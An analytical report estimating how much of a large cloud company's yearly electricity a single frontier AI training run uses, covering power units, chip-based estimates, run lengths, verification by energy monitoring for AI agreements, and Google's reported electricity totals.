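# How much of a large cloud company's electricity does one frontier AI training run use?

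## The comparison and the units it needs

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta run data centers on the largest scale, and each uses tens of terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year. Part of that electricity goes into training artificial intelligence (AI) models. A training run for one of the most advanced models draws roughly 100 megawatts (MW) to 1 gigawatt (GW) continuously for weeks or months.

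For a company that uses 40 TWh a year, a run of 100 MW lasting 90 days takes about 0.5 percent of the yearly total. A run of 1 GW takes about 5 percent if it lasts 90 days and about 22 percent if it lasts a year. Whether an outsider could notice the run in the published total also depends on how much the total changes from year to year and how accurate it is. If the company's use rose by 8 TWh in a year, only the year-long gigawatt run would use more than the increase. An error of 1 percent in the total, or 0.4 TWh, would exceed the electricity used by the 100 MW run but not by either gigawatt run.

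### Training runs and hyperscalers

Training is the stage at which a model learns patterns from data, before anyone uses it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced current ones. According to Ostrovsky's guide for the research organization Epoch AI, *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026), a recent frontier training run takes around 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. To finish in a reasonable time, companies spread that work over hundreds of thousands of specialized chips called graphics processing units (GPUs).

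A run here means one job with a beginning and an end. It excludes the earlier experiments and abandoned models, which according to Ostrovsky use many times as much computing as the final run. It also excludes inference, the work of answering users once the model is finished. Inference probably accounts for most of AI's electricity, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). So one run's share of a company's electricity will usually be well below AI's total share.

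A hyperscaler is a company that runs data centers on the largest scale, and here the term means Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta. The first three rent out much of their computing to other firms, while Meta has built mainly for its own services. A hyperscaler's fleet electricity is all the electricity it reports using in a year. Its reporting boundary is the rule that decides which buildings and equipment count toward that total, including whether offices, warehouses and rented space in other firms' buildings do. Fleet electricity includes a training run only if the building that hosts the run is inside the boundary.

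### Power, energy and overhead

Power is the rate at which energy is used. Engineers give the power of a large facility in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW), where 1 GW is 1,000 MW. Multiplying power by time gives energy, so a 1 MW load running for an hour uses one megawatt-hour (MWh). A gigawatt-hour (GWh) is 1,000 MWh, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is 1,000 GWh.

News about data centers mostly uses gigawatts, while company reports mostly use megawatt-hours or terawatt-hours, so comparing them requires a conversion. A run that draws 1 GW for 90 days (2,160 hours) uses 2,160 GWh, or 2.16 TWh. A company that uses 40 TWh (40,000 GWh) in a year (8,760 hours) draws about 4.6 GW on average, which is its average fleet power.

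The gigawatt figure in an announcement is usually the site's capacity, the most power it can draw. Run power is the average power drawn over the whole run, measured at the data center's meter, so it includes cooling and other overhead. A run at a 1 GW site has a run power of 1 GW only if it keeps the entire site at full load throughout.

Operators express the overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data center's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. The online reference Longterm Wiki gives 1.1 to 1.5 as the typical range for modern data centers, so a data center whose computing equipment draws 100 MW could draw 110 to 150 MW in total.

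PUE counts everything in the server room as computing equipment, including ordinary processors, memory, network switches and the fans inside the servers, as well as the AI chips. This probably explains most of the gap between a PUE of 1.2, which means that 83 percent of the electricity goes to computing equipment, and Ostrovsky's statement that less than half of an AI data center's power goes to the chips themselves. Multiplying the number of chips by the power rating of one chip, and then by PUE, will therefore give an estimate that is too low.

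### The share and the three standard runs

With the units settled, the calculation is short:

share = run power × hours ÷ fleet electricity

A training run's energy use is its power multiplied by the number of hours it lasts. The table compares three standard runs (100 MW for 90 days, 1 GW for 90 days and 1 GW for a year) with company electricity totals of 20, 40 and 60 TWh. These totals are round numbers for illustration, not any company's actual figures.

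| Standard run | Hours | Run energy | Share of 20 TWh | Share of 40 TWh | Share of 60 TWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW for 90 days | 2,160 | 0.216 TWh | 1.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 1 GW for 90 days | 2,160 | 2.16 TWh | 10.8% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| 1 GW for a year | 8,760 | 8.76 TWh | 43.8% | 21.9% | 14.6% |

Our World in Data cites an Epoch AI estimate of 0.31 TWh for training Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. That is about one and a half times the energy of the 100 MW run. The comparison includes gigawatt runs because the power used by training runs is roughly doubling every year, according to Ostrovsky. The year-long run is best read as an upper limit, in which a company uses a full gigawatt for twelve months to train one model or several in succession.

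The same formula can be written as the product of two ratios, run power divided by average fleet power and training days divided by days in the year. At a company that uses 40 TWh a year, a 1 GW run takes about 22 percent of average fleet power while it lasts. If it lasts 90 days, its share of the year's electricity is 5.4 percent. A short run of any size has a smaller share of the yearly total than of average power for the same reason. If the run is split evenly between two reporting years, each year's total includes only 1.08 TWh of it, or 2.7 percent.

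### Why anyone asks

The question comes from work on international agreements about AI. Governments that agree to limit large training runs will want to check on one another, and a large run needs electricity. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) list energy monitoring among ten methods for detecting unauthorized training or unauthorized data centers, and class it as something a state could do without the other side's permission. A verifier would measure the energy that reaches a data center, convert it into an approximate number of operations, and judge whether the facility is larger than the agreement allows. The researchers add that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations, and that the conversion from energy to operations needs more research.

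Converting electricity use to computing operations gives only a rough estimate. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite an estimate that chips' performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. On that trend, a terawatt-hour powers about 2.6 times as many operations on chips two years newer, so a verifier who does not know the chips' age can misjudge the number of operations by more than a factor of two.

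Scher and Thiergart also describe a narrower use of electricity data, which they call power accounting. An inspector calculates how much power a data center should draw from the number and type of its declared chips, then compares the result with the actual draw. Using the data sheet for Nvidia's server, they put the draw of 100,000 H100 chips at about 130 MW. With a PUE of 1.2, that becomes 156 MW at the meter. If the meter showed 200 MW, the extra 44 MW could power about 28,000 more H100s. They note that the method is difficult to apply at sites that mix old chips with new ones or AI chips with other equipment.

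Later work has mostly focused on finding data centers rather than training runs. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue that even coarse information on power use can help expose data centers that a state has not declared, but that it reveals very little about what the chips are computing. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reviewed eight proposals for international agreements and found that five include power monitoring to detect hidden facilities. They caution that the size of a load does not by itself identify a site as an AI data center, since smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw large, steady loads. US officials have counted 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW, more than ten times the power of a 1 GW run.

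In October 2026, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reported a much stronger result for electricity data, using the rhythm of a facility's power draw instead of the quantity of energy. During training, the chips alternate about once a second between heavy computation and a quieter phase in which they exchange results, and the building's power draw rises and falls with them. In simulations where the operator did not try to hide, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases. It requires at least two meter readings a second at the facility. The power traces were modeled rather than measured at a real data center, and other loads with a similar cycle also set off the detector. Still, the result goes well beyond what Harack and colleagues thought possible a year earlier, when they wrote that even fine-grained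 power data could not reliably show what kind of work a data center was doing.

All of these proposals measure electricity use at a chip, a building or a grid. None relies on a company's yearly total, which is far coarser in both space and time. A meter that takes two readings a second produces more than 15 million numbers for one site over 90 days, whereas the yearly total is one number for all the company's sites and doesn't capture the once-a-second rhythm. In this literature, Wasil and colleagues come closest to using such a total when they mention, as a precedent, that economists have compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and suspected exaggeration where the two diverged.

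Yearly totals are attractive because companies already publish them, so using them requires no inspectors or new meters. More detailed public data are scarce. Eric Masanet, a professor at the UCSB Bren School, told Congress that most US data center operators do not publicly report the energy demand of individual facilities, according to the school's summary of his testimony. Of the four hyperscalers, the summary lists only Meta as disclosing electricity use at that level.

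### Growth and error

There are two ways for a run to go unnoticed in a yearly total, and they call for separate tests.

One test compares the run with annual growth, the rise in fleet electricity from one reporting year to the next. Suppose a company goes from 40 to 48 TWh. The 100 MW run equals less than 3 percent of that rise and the 90-day gigawatt run 27 percent, while the year-long gigawatt run is slightly larger than the whole rise. An outsider who sees the extra 8 TWh cannot tell a 90-day run from new web servers. But if outsiders can predict most of the growth, comparing the run with all of it makes the run look easier to hide than it is. Someone with good reason to expect a rise of 7 to 9 TWh would notice an unexplained 2 TWh on top. A fairer comparison uses the growth residual, the part of the growth that an outsider could not have predicted from earlier years.

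A training run increases a company's electricity use only by the amount it uses beyond what the same chips would otherwise have used. If the chips behind a 90-day gigawatt run would have drawn 80 percent as much power on other work, the run uses 2.16 TWh but adds only about 0.43 TWh to the company's total.

The other test compares the run with the reporting error, which is the uncertainty in the published figure. A company that rounds to the nearest terawatt-hour can be off by half a terawatt-hour, more than twice the energy of the 100 MW run. Differences in what is counted can matter far more. Two widely used estimates of the electricity used by all the world's data centers in 2025 are 485 and 788 TWh, and Our World in Data attributes up to about two-thirds of the difference to cryptocurrency mining, which only the higher estimate includes. A company that reads its own meters should be much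 more accurate than these industry-wide estimates, but it can also change what it counts from one year to the next.

The two tests can give opposite answers. If growth is 8 TWh and the error in the published total is 1 percent, the 90-day gigawatt run is about a quarter of the growth and about five times the error. The total would be accurate enough to reflect the run's electricity, but an outsider still couldn't tell what the electricity was for. A better forecast of the company's growth might help with that, but better meters would not.

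## How much electricity one training run uses

Developers rarely publish the power that a frontier training run draws, so most figures are outsiders' estimates. The best starting point is a chip count, if the company has announced one. Researchers then convert chips into run power by multiplication:

run power = number of chips × power rating per chip × server and network overhead × average utilization × PUE

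### From the chip to the meter

xAI trained Grok 3 on a cluster of about 100,000 H100 chips. Nvidia rates each chip at 700 watts (W), which gives 70 megawatts (MW) for the chips alone. The servers that hold the chips, usually eight in each, also need power for their other parts. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that Epoch AI prepared for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), puts the maximum draw of a common eight-chip server at 10.2 kilowatts (kW), or 1,275 W per chip. Epoch AI estimates that equipment outside the servers, mainly network switches and management computers, adds another 14 percent.

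These figures all describe equipment at full load, but EPRI cites an estimate that AI servers draw about 70 percent of their rated power on average. The last factor is the building's overhead, for which the example uses a PUE of 1.2, the default for hyperscalers in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

| Step | Factor | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips at 700 W | | 70 MW |
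| Rest of the server | × 1.82 | 128 MW |
| Network and other computing equipment | × 1.14 | 145 MW |
| Average utilization | × 0.7 | 102 MW |
| PUE | × 1.2 | 122 MW |

By this estimate, the run draws about 122 MW, which comes to 0.26 TWh over 90 days. The last two factors are the least certain. Across the 99 large sites that Epoch AI tracks, average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. Combining that range with a PUE between 1.1 and 1.4 gives 96 to 163 MW. A long training run probably falls in the upper half of the power range, since its developer wants to keep the chips busy.

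Engineers also use "utilization" to mean the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a run achieves, which EPRI puts at 30 to 40 percent for most large runs. A chip that completes a third of its theoretical operations can still draw most of its rated power, because it also uses electricity while moving data and waiting for other chips. Using 35 percent instead of 70 here would therefore wrongly halve the estimate.

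xAI's own site offers a rough check. EPRI gives the peak capacity of the Memphis data center, with 100,000 H100s, as around 150 MW. Without the 70 percent factor, the calculation above gives a peak of 174 MW, about 16 percent more. If 150 MW is the true peak with cooling included, average run power would be nearer 105 MW. The 156 MW that Scher and Thiergart's method gives for the same number of chips is also a peak figure, since it assumes that every server runs at its full rating.

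A cluster's electricity use depends on the type of chip as well as the number. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists server power of 1,275 W for each H100, 1,833 W for Nvidia's newer GB200 and 1,944 W for the GB300. Under the same assumptions, a cluster of 100,000 GB200s would draw about 176 MW, 44 percent more than the H100 cluster, and do about two and a half times as much computing. Researchers often express computing capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of H100s that could do the same work. Multiplying that number by an H100's power would overestimate the electricity use of a GB200 cluster by about three-quarters.

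### What chip ratings leave out

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that GPUs draw about 40 percent of the power in a frontier AI data center. The calculation uses specifications for GB200 systems. A whole server draws 1.53 times as much power as its GPUs, all computing equipment draws 1.14 times as much as the servers, and the site draws 1.4 times as much as the computing equipment. Together, these factors mean the site draws 2.44 times as much power as its GPUs. Multiplying the number of GPUs by their rated power therefore leaves out well over half of the site's peak power.

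That result applies at peak operation. The 1.4 is what Epoch AI calls peak PUE, the ratio when everything is running at its maximum. The PUE that companies report is a yearly average and is usually lower. With a PUE of 1.2 instead of 1.4, the GPU share for the same equipment rises to 48 percent. For the older H100, the share is about 40 percent, because the rest of an H100 server uses more power relative to the chips.

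An estimate of a run's energy has to adjust the chips' power ratings both upward for overhead and downward for average utilization. In the H100 example, the chip ratings alone give 70 MW, 43 percent below the estimated run power of 122 MW. Epoch AI multiplies chip ratings by 2.5 to estimate how much power all the world's AI chips would require. That multiplier is reasonable for estimating capacity, but for this cluster it would give 175 MW, about 43 percent above the run's estimated average power.

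### The largest runs with public estimates

EPRI puts the largest training runs of 2025 at 100 to 150 MW each. The top of that range comes from xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, which used at least 100,000 H100s. Grok 4's figure is less certain than Grok 3's because xAI doubled its Memphis site to 200,000 chips during 2025 and has not made clear how many were online for that model. By comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4 drew about 22 MW during training. These are peak figures, based on equipment capacity.

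Epoch AI also measured how fast peak power has grown. For the white paper, it fitted a trend to models that ranked among the five largest by training computation and had enough public information for a power estimate, then moved the line up to represent the largest runs. The trend rose 2.2-fold a year from 2018 to 2025. A broader set of models, going back 15 years, gave 2.1-fold growth a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.3. Individual runs can differ greatly from the trend. The line reaches about 80 MW at the start of 2025, when Grok 3's cluster was already at 150 MW.

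In EPRI's simplified account, the number of operations in a frontier run grows about fourfold a year, runs get 26 percent longer, and chips do 40 percent more work per unit of energy. Dividing 4 by 1.26 and by 1.4 gives power growth of about 2.3-fold a year. Longer runs need less power but the same energy, because they spread the same work over more days. The energy per run therefore grows by 4 divided by 1.4, or nearly threefold a year. A company's yearly electricity use is measured as energy, so a run's share of it can rise faster than the growth in megawatts suggests.

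Very little information is available on the models of 2026. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* charts the highest power estimate in Epoch AI's model database, and in August 2026 the chart's text still described the record as "over one hundred megawatts". Epoch AI still lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, as the largest known run. The database depends on what companies disclose, so this is weak evidence that runs stopped growing. A commenter's informed guess in the forum thread *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* is that two leading models of late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, were probably the right size for a cluster of 100,000 H100s and may have used that much computing or slightly more.

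Disclosure is poor at every company, though it varies. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has disclosed its computing capacity over time in terms of electrical power. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) have not. OpenAI's figures cover all of its computing and don't separate out individual training runs. Musk has announced chip counts for xAI, and Meta has documented the training of Llama 3.1. For Anthropic, the best available capacity figure is 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, from a memo that its rival OpenAI wrote for investors. Epoch AI labels its estimate of the computation used to train Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 "speculative".

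When the number of chips is unknown, a run's electricity use can be estimated from its number of operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, and a typical run achieves perhaps 35 percent of that. A run of 10²⁷ operations, twice as many as Grok 4 used, would need about 800 million chip-hours. At the worked example's 1.22 kW per chip, it would use just under 1 TWh. The same run on GB200s would use about 0.55 TWh, equivalent to 230 MW for 100 days.

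This method is less reliable than counting chips. It gives 0.48 TWh for Grok 4, while Epoch AI estimates 0.31 TWh. Lower-precision arithmetic might explain part of the gap, since 8-bit training can in theory double the work done per unit of energy. The largest runs also may not have reached 10²⁷ operations by 2026. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the first pretraining run of that size would not come until 2027. GPT-5 had just broken the trend toward larger runs by using less pretraining than GPT-4.5.

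If peak power instead kept growing 2.2-fold a year from 100 MW at the start of 2025, the largest run at the end of 2026 would peak at about 480 MW and average around 340 MW. No public evidence links a particular model to a figure that high.

### Why a 1 GW site need not host a 1 GW run

More public evidence exists about data centers than about training runs, and Epoch AI uses permits, company statements and satellite images to track data center capacity. At the end of November 2026, the largest known AI data center was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. Epoch AI estimates that its computing equipment can draw 1,246 MW, a measure called IT power. Next were Amazon's New Carlisle site, with 1,037 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle owns, with 824 MW. The order changes quickly. Earlier that month, New Carlisle was first and Colossus 2 had about 946 MW. According to Epoch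 AI's *AI energy use*, the capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. That is 2.3-fold growth a year, close to the growth rate of the power used by training runs.

These figures are IT capacities, not the average power a run would draw, and they leave out cooling and other building overhead, which add 20 to 50 percent. With a peak PUE of 1.4, Colossus 2 would have a total capacity of about 1,740 MW. At 70 percent average utilization, it would draw about 1,220 MW if SpaceXAI gave the whole site to one run. The same calculation for New Carlisle, with the hyperscaler PUE of 1.2, gives about 870 MW. On these assumptions, Colossus 2 is the only site in the world that could power a run averaging 1 GW, and no hyperscaler owns it. Errors in the IT power estimates could change this conclusion, since Epoch AI expects them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true values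 only about 80 percent of the time.

Owners also split sites among several companies. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding software company Cursor as the users of Colossus 2, and OpenAI and Microsoft share a Microsoft site near Atlanta. Even a company with a site to itself uses the chips for other work, such as answering customers, testing ideas and training smaller models. Josh You told Transformer that training a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute would have tied up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which "would be pretty irresponsible".

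The computing capacity available to a training run also depends on when it starts, because operators bring large sites online in blocks. Colossus 2 had the computing power of about 560,000 H100s in April 2026 and 1,475,000 at the end of November. A model that began training there in the spring started with well under half of the site's current record capacity.

A single run can also spread over several sites. Google trained its Gemini models in data centers in separate metropolitan areas, and EPRI reports that companies have linked training sites 15 to 50 miles apart. The size of the largest site is therefore not a firm limit on the largest run. It is a better guide to how large a run a developer could do without the delays and engineering problems of long-distance training.

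The yearly total also depends on what the owner does with the site after a run. Chips are too expensive to leave idle, so the site moves on to other work and its power draw may hardly fall. EPRI cites Amazon and Anthropic's planned 2 GW campus, which could support one very large run but might also serve users or train smaller models.

### What counts as one run

Frontier models are trained in several stages, starting with pretraining, which usually takes months and teaches the model from vast amounts of text and other data. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that led to good results. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) counts both stages as part of the final run. That seems right for a comparison with a company's total electricity use, since both stages use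 power at the company's sites.

Electricity estimates based on operation counts are less reliable for reinforcement learning. The model spends much of this stage generating its own attempts, which uses the chips less efficiently than pretraining does. Denain and Wu assume that pretraining reaches 15 to 35 percent of the chips' top speed and that reinforcement learning reaches considerably less. Each operation therefore takes more chip time, and probably more electricity. Reinforcement learning can also run on different clusters from pretraining, so an observer who follows one site may miss it.

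Several models can share one pretraining run. If each model's total includes that run, adding the totals together counts the same electricity several times. Epoch AI assumes that the extra training for OpenAI's first reasoning models, the o-series, took between 1 and 30 percent as much computation as training the models they were probably built on.

Failed attempts and experiments make a much bigger difference. Before a final run, a developer tests training methods at smaller scales, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. The final runs of the models it released, including GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and several others, together accounted for roughly $500 million of that, or 9.6 percent. The share was 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, two much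 smaller Chinese developers that had to disclose their spending when they went public.

These are shares of spending, and the electricity shares may differ somewhat because experiments involve more waiting and failed jobs, during which the chips cost the same to rent but draw less power. The OpenAI figure also relies on investor documents from September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter of the year, and on Epoch AI's guess that OpenAI spread its research costs over two years. Still, only a very large error would turn a tenth into a majority.

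OpenAI's disclosed capacity allows rough energy estimates for these categories. Its year-end capacity was 0.2 GW in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and 1.9 GW in 2025. Epoch AI thinks these are most likely IT power figures. If capacity grew at a steady percentage rate within each year, it averaged about 0.36 GW in 2024 and 1.13 GW in 2025. If utilization was 70 percent and PUE was 1.2, OpenAI's computing used about 2.7 TWh in 2024 and 8.3 TWh in 2025.

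OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on computing in 2024, about $5 billion of it on research and development. Dividing the electricity in the same proportions as this spending gives the following amounts.

| What is counted, OpenAI in 2024 | Electricity | Share of a 40 TWh company |
|---|---|---|
| Final runs of released models | 0.19 TWh | 0.5% |
| All research and development | 2.0 TWh | 4.9% |
| All computing, including inference | 2.7 TWh | 6.7% |

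The first row is close to the smallest standard run, 100 MW for 90 days, and the second is close to 1 GW for 90 days. The answer therefore differs tenfold depending on whether it covers only the final run or the whole program behind it. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI divided its computing roughly evenly between research and development and inference in 2025. With that split, the development program would have used about 4 TWh, nearly twice as much as the 90-day gigawatt run.

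An agreement that limits individual runs would naturally measure the final run. An agreement that limits all AI development would also need to count the experiments, which would be easier to see in a yearly total because they use more electricity than the final run. But the experiments consist of many jobs of different sizes, spread over the year and often over many sites, so a total of 4 TWh is weak evidence about whether any one job was large.

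### How long runs last

Most recent large training runs with disclosed or estimated durations took three to six months. GPT-4 reportedly took 90 to 100 days and Llama 3.1 about 90. EPRI estimates that xAI may have trained Grok 3 for around 120 days, based on Musk's posts about when the cluster came online and when pretraining finished. Falcon-180B had the longest disclosed run among recent large models, at 180 days. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI uses a range of 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s.

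Training runs have been getting longer. EPRI reports that their length has grown 26 percent a year since 2010 for notable models and around 50 percent a year since 2018 for frontier models. Run length has a practical limit because chips and training methods keep improving, so a developer that starts later can finish at the same time with a better model. EPRI cites a 2022 analysis that puts the longest sensible run at 14 to 15 months. The real limit is probably much shorter because of competition, since a developer that trains a model for a year releases nothing from that run while its rivals release several models.

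Adding durations lets us compare the estimates with the standard runs. The first two rows below use the per-chip power from the worked example, and the last two assume a 100-day run.

| Run | Run power | Duration | Run energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, middle of Epoch AI's ranges | 85 MW | 128 days | 0.26 TWh |
| Grok 3, with 100,000 H100s | 122 MW | 120 days | 0.35 TWh |
| 10²⁷ operations on GB200s | 230 MW | 100 days | 0.55 TWh |
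| 2.2-fold trend extended to the end of 2026 | 340 MW | 100 days | 0.81 TWh |

The estimate for Grok 3 rises to 0.41 TWh with the PUE of 1.4 that Epoch AI assumes for operators other than hyperscalers. Even so, all the runs with usable public data are estimated to have used one to two times as much electricity as the smallest standard run, which draws 100 MW for 90 days and uses 0.216 TWh. That standard run is the closest match to documented practice, though if anything it is slightly small.

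The largest training runs of late 2026 probably use more electricity than any documented run. A reasonable guess is 0.5 to 1 TWh each, which falls between the 100 MW run and the 90-day gigawatt run and equals 1.3 to 2.5 percent of the yearly electricity of a company that uses 40 TWh. Running a full gigawatt for 90 days at a single site became possible only very recently, and there is no public evidence that anyone has done it. A gigawatt for a whole year would use 8.76 TWh, slightly more than all of OpenAI's computing used in 2025. That amount is more realistic for a company's entire AI program than for one model.

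## Google: a large fleet that trains its own models

Google used 43.6 TWh of electricity in 2025, an average of almost 5 GW. Comparing a training run with that total is relatively simple because Google designs its own AI chips, owns most of its data centers and trains the Gemini models itself. Most of the electricity for a Gemini run should therefore be in that total, which also includes the electricity for other developers' training runs on chips they rent from Google.

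### Electricity from 2019 to 2025

The figures for 2020 to 2024 below come from Google's *Environmental Report 2025* (2025). The 2025 figures come from Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report*, which reviews the environmental data of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The data include Alphabet's other subsidiaries. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) gives no figure for 2019 but puts 2025 demand at roughly 3.5 times the 2019 level, which implies about 12.5 TWh in 2019.

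| Year | Total | Data centers only | Growth in total | Average fleet power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 12.5 TWh | | | 1.4 GW |
| 2020 | 15.17 TWh | 14.43 TWh | about 21% | 1.7 GW |
| 2021 | 18.29 TWh | 17.66 TWh | 21% | 2.1 GW |
| 2022 | 21.78 TWh | 20.81 TWh | 19% | 2.5 GW |
| 2023 | 25.31 TWh | 24.29 TWh | 16% | 2.9 GW |
| 2024 | 32.18 TWh | 30.83 TWh | 27% | 3.7 GW |
| 2025 | 43.59 TWh | 42.42 TWh | 37% | 5.0 GW |

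Google's total electricity use grew 37 percent in 2025, and its data centers' use grew 38.4 percent. The first figure comes from Google's own *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (Brandt, 2026), which describes it as the largest load growth in the company's history. The second comes from S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results* (2026). The headline of New Project Media's *Google's global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* (2026) applies a 39 percent rise to the company total, but the article itself describes an increase of 11.8 TWh, or almost 39 percent, in data center use. S&P Global reports the same increase.

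Neither rate quite matches the table. Google's total rose only 35.4 percent from the 32.18 TWh it first reported for 2024. Growth of 37 percent implies a 2024 total of about 31.8 TWh, so Google probably lowered its 2024 figure by around 0.4 TWh in the 2026 report. That difference is more electricity than a 100 MW training run uses in 90 days.

A fourth figure, 44.0 TWh, is Google's total energy use in 2025. It also counts fuel and purchased heat, steam and cooling, so it is the wrong figure for this comparison.

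### The share each run would take

Dividing the standard runs by the 2025 figures gives these shares:

| Standard run | Company total (43.59 TWh) | Data centers only (42.42 TWh) | North America (32.15 TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW for 90 days | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 1 GW for 90 days | 5.0% | 5.1% | 6.7% |
| 1 GW for a year | 20.1% | 20.7% | 27.2% |

Data centers use 97 percent of Google's electricity, so leaving out offices barely changes a training run's share. Comparing the run with only its own region's electricity raises the share more. Google divides its total into four regions. North America used 74 percent of the electricity in 2025. Europe, the Middle East and Africa together used 6.3 TWh, Asia Pacific used 4.5 TWh, and Latin America used 0.6 TWh.

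A 90-day run at one gigawatt would use 2.16 TWh. That is about a third of Google's electricity use in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, nearly half of its use in Asia Pacific, and more than three times its use in Latin America. From 2024 to 2025, Google's use in these regions rose by about 1.4, 1.0 and 0.1 TWh, respectively. Such a run could have taken place in one of them in 2025 only if other electricity use there fell or the run replaced work that the same chips would have done. The regional figures are much less informative about North America, where use rose by about 9 TWh.

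The share also depends on the year. The same 90-day, one-gigawatt run would have taken 14 percent of Google's electricity in 2020, when the total was about a third of its 2025 level. Google's total rose about 24 percent a year from 2020 to 2025, but the energy used by a frontier run nearly tripled each year, by EPRI's figures. If Gemini runs followed that trend, their share of Google's electricity rose.

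### What the total includes

Alphabet reports on the facilities and equipment it operates, whether or not it owns them, a rule called operational control. According to Ernst & Young, this covers owned and leased data centers, offices and other assets around the world. The electricity total also includes power that Google generates on its own sites, so a training run powered by on-site gas turbines would still count. Google generated very little power this way in 2025, but the amount may grow. In the first half of 2026, Google acquired Intersect Power's data center and energy development business. S&P Global expects the acquisition to help Google build data centers beside their own power plants.

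The main complication is colocation, in which a company installs its servers in a building that another firm runs. Alphabet counts emissions from the electricity its own servers use there as part of its operations, but puts emissions from the building's cooling, lighting and security in a separate category for leased assets. Its electricity total likewise appears to leave out that overhead.

Google's total would include only part of the electricity metered for a run in such a building. The global average PUE in a 2025 industry survey was 1.54, which means overhead uses 35 percent of a building's electricity. At that PUE, a run drawing 100 MW at the meter would add only 65 MW to the reported figure. At a Google campus with a PUE of 1.09, the full 100 MW would count.

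Google does not publish the overhead it leaves out, but its emissions data allow a rough estimate. The leased-assets category came to 555,000 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025. At average grid intensity, Google's electricity that year produced about 0.35 tons per megawatt-hour. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 1.6 TWh. The true figure is probably lower, perhaps 1.2 TWh, because the category also includes emissions from producing fuel and from losses on power lines.

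So the missing overhead is around 3 to 4 percent of Google's total. If the buildings it is missing from have PUEs between 1.3 and 1.54, Google's own servers in them used about 2 to 5 TWh, or 5 to 12 percent of the total. Most of Google's computing therefore takes place in buildings whose overhead is included in the total.

### Other developers' runs in the same total

Google's electricity total covers the equipment it operates, regardless of whose models train on it. Google says its data centers power Search, YouTube, Google Cloud and Gemini, but it does not report the electricity for each use separately. When a cloud customer trains a model on servers in a Google data center, that electricity should count toward Google's total, as Gemini's does.

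Alphabet's emissions accounts support this reading. Companies report emissions from assets they own and lease to others in a separate category, and Alphabet calls its emissions in that category insignificant. If it treated rented cloud servers as leased-out assets, those emissions would be large.

Anthropic is the most important such customer for this question because it trains its own frontier models. In October 2025 it announced that it would use up to one million of Google's AI chips, with well over a gigawatt of capacity due to come online in 2026. One gigawatt of capacity running at 70 percent for a full year would use 6.1 TWh, or 14 percent of Google's 2025 total. That new capacity could have added little to the 2025 total, but it may make up a noticeable part of the 2026 total.

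Even then, the total would not show whether the chips had been training models for Google, training models for Anthropic, or serving users. It would also exclude any chips that Google supplied for a building where another company operates them. A verifier would need records of who used which servers, whether to measure Anthropic's runs or to subtract Anthropic's share when measuring Google's.

### What Google has disclosed about training Gemini

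Google trains Gemini on tensor processing units (TPUs), AI chips it designs for its own data centers. *Gemini: A Family of Highly Capable Multimodal Models* (2023) reports that Google trained Gemini Ultra, the largest first-generation model, on TPU v4 chips in several data centers. Google installs these chips in groups of 4,096, called pods. It trained the models in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) on newer TPU v5p chips, in pods of 8,960 that were also spread over several data centers. Neither paper gives the number of pods, the length of the run, the names of the sites or the electricity used.

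A training run spread over several sites is harder to observe at any one of them because each meter records only part of the load. The company's total is unaffected, as long as it covers all the sites. In this one respect, a yearly total is better evidence than a single building's meter.

The missing site names matter little for estimating a run's power because Google's campuses are similarly efficient. In 2024 their PUEs ranged from 1.06 in Columbus, Ohio, to 1.16 in Storey County, Nevada, with a fleet average of 1.09. Choosing the wrong campus would change the estimate by less than 10 percent.

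Google publishes PUE and water use for individual locations, but not electricity use. Water use is a poor substitute for it. In Nevada, the Henderson campus consumed 239 million gallons in 2025 and the Storey County site only 7 million, but that gap could reflect different cooling systems as much as different amounts of computing.

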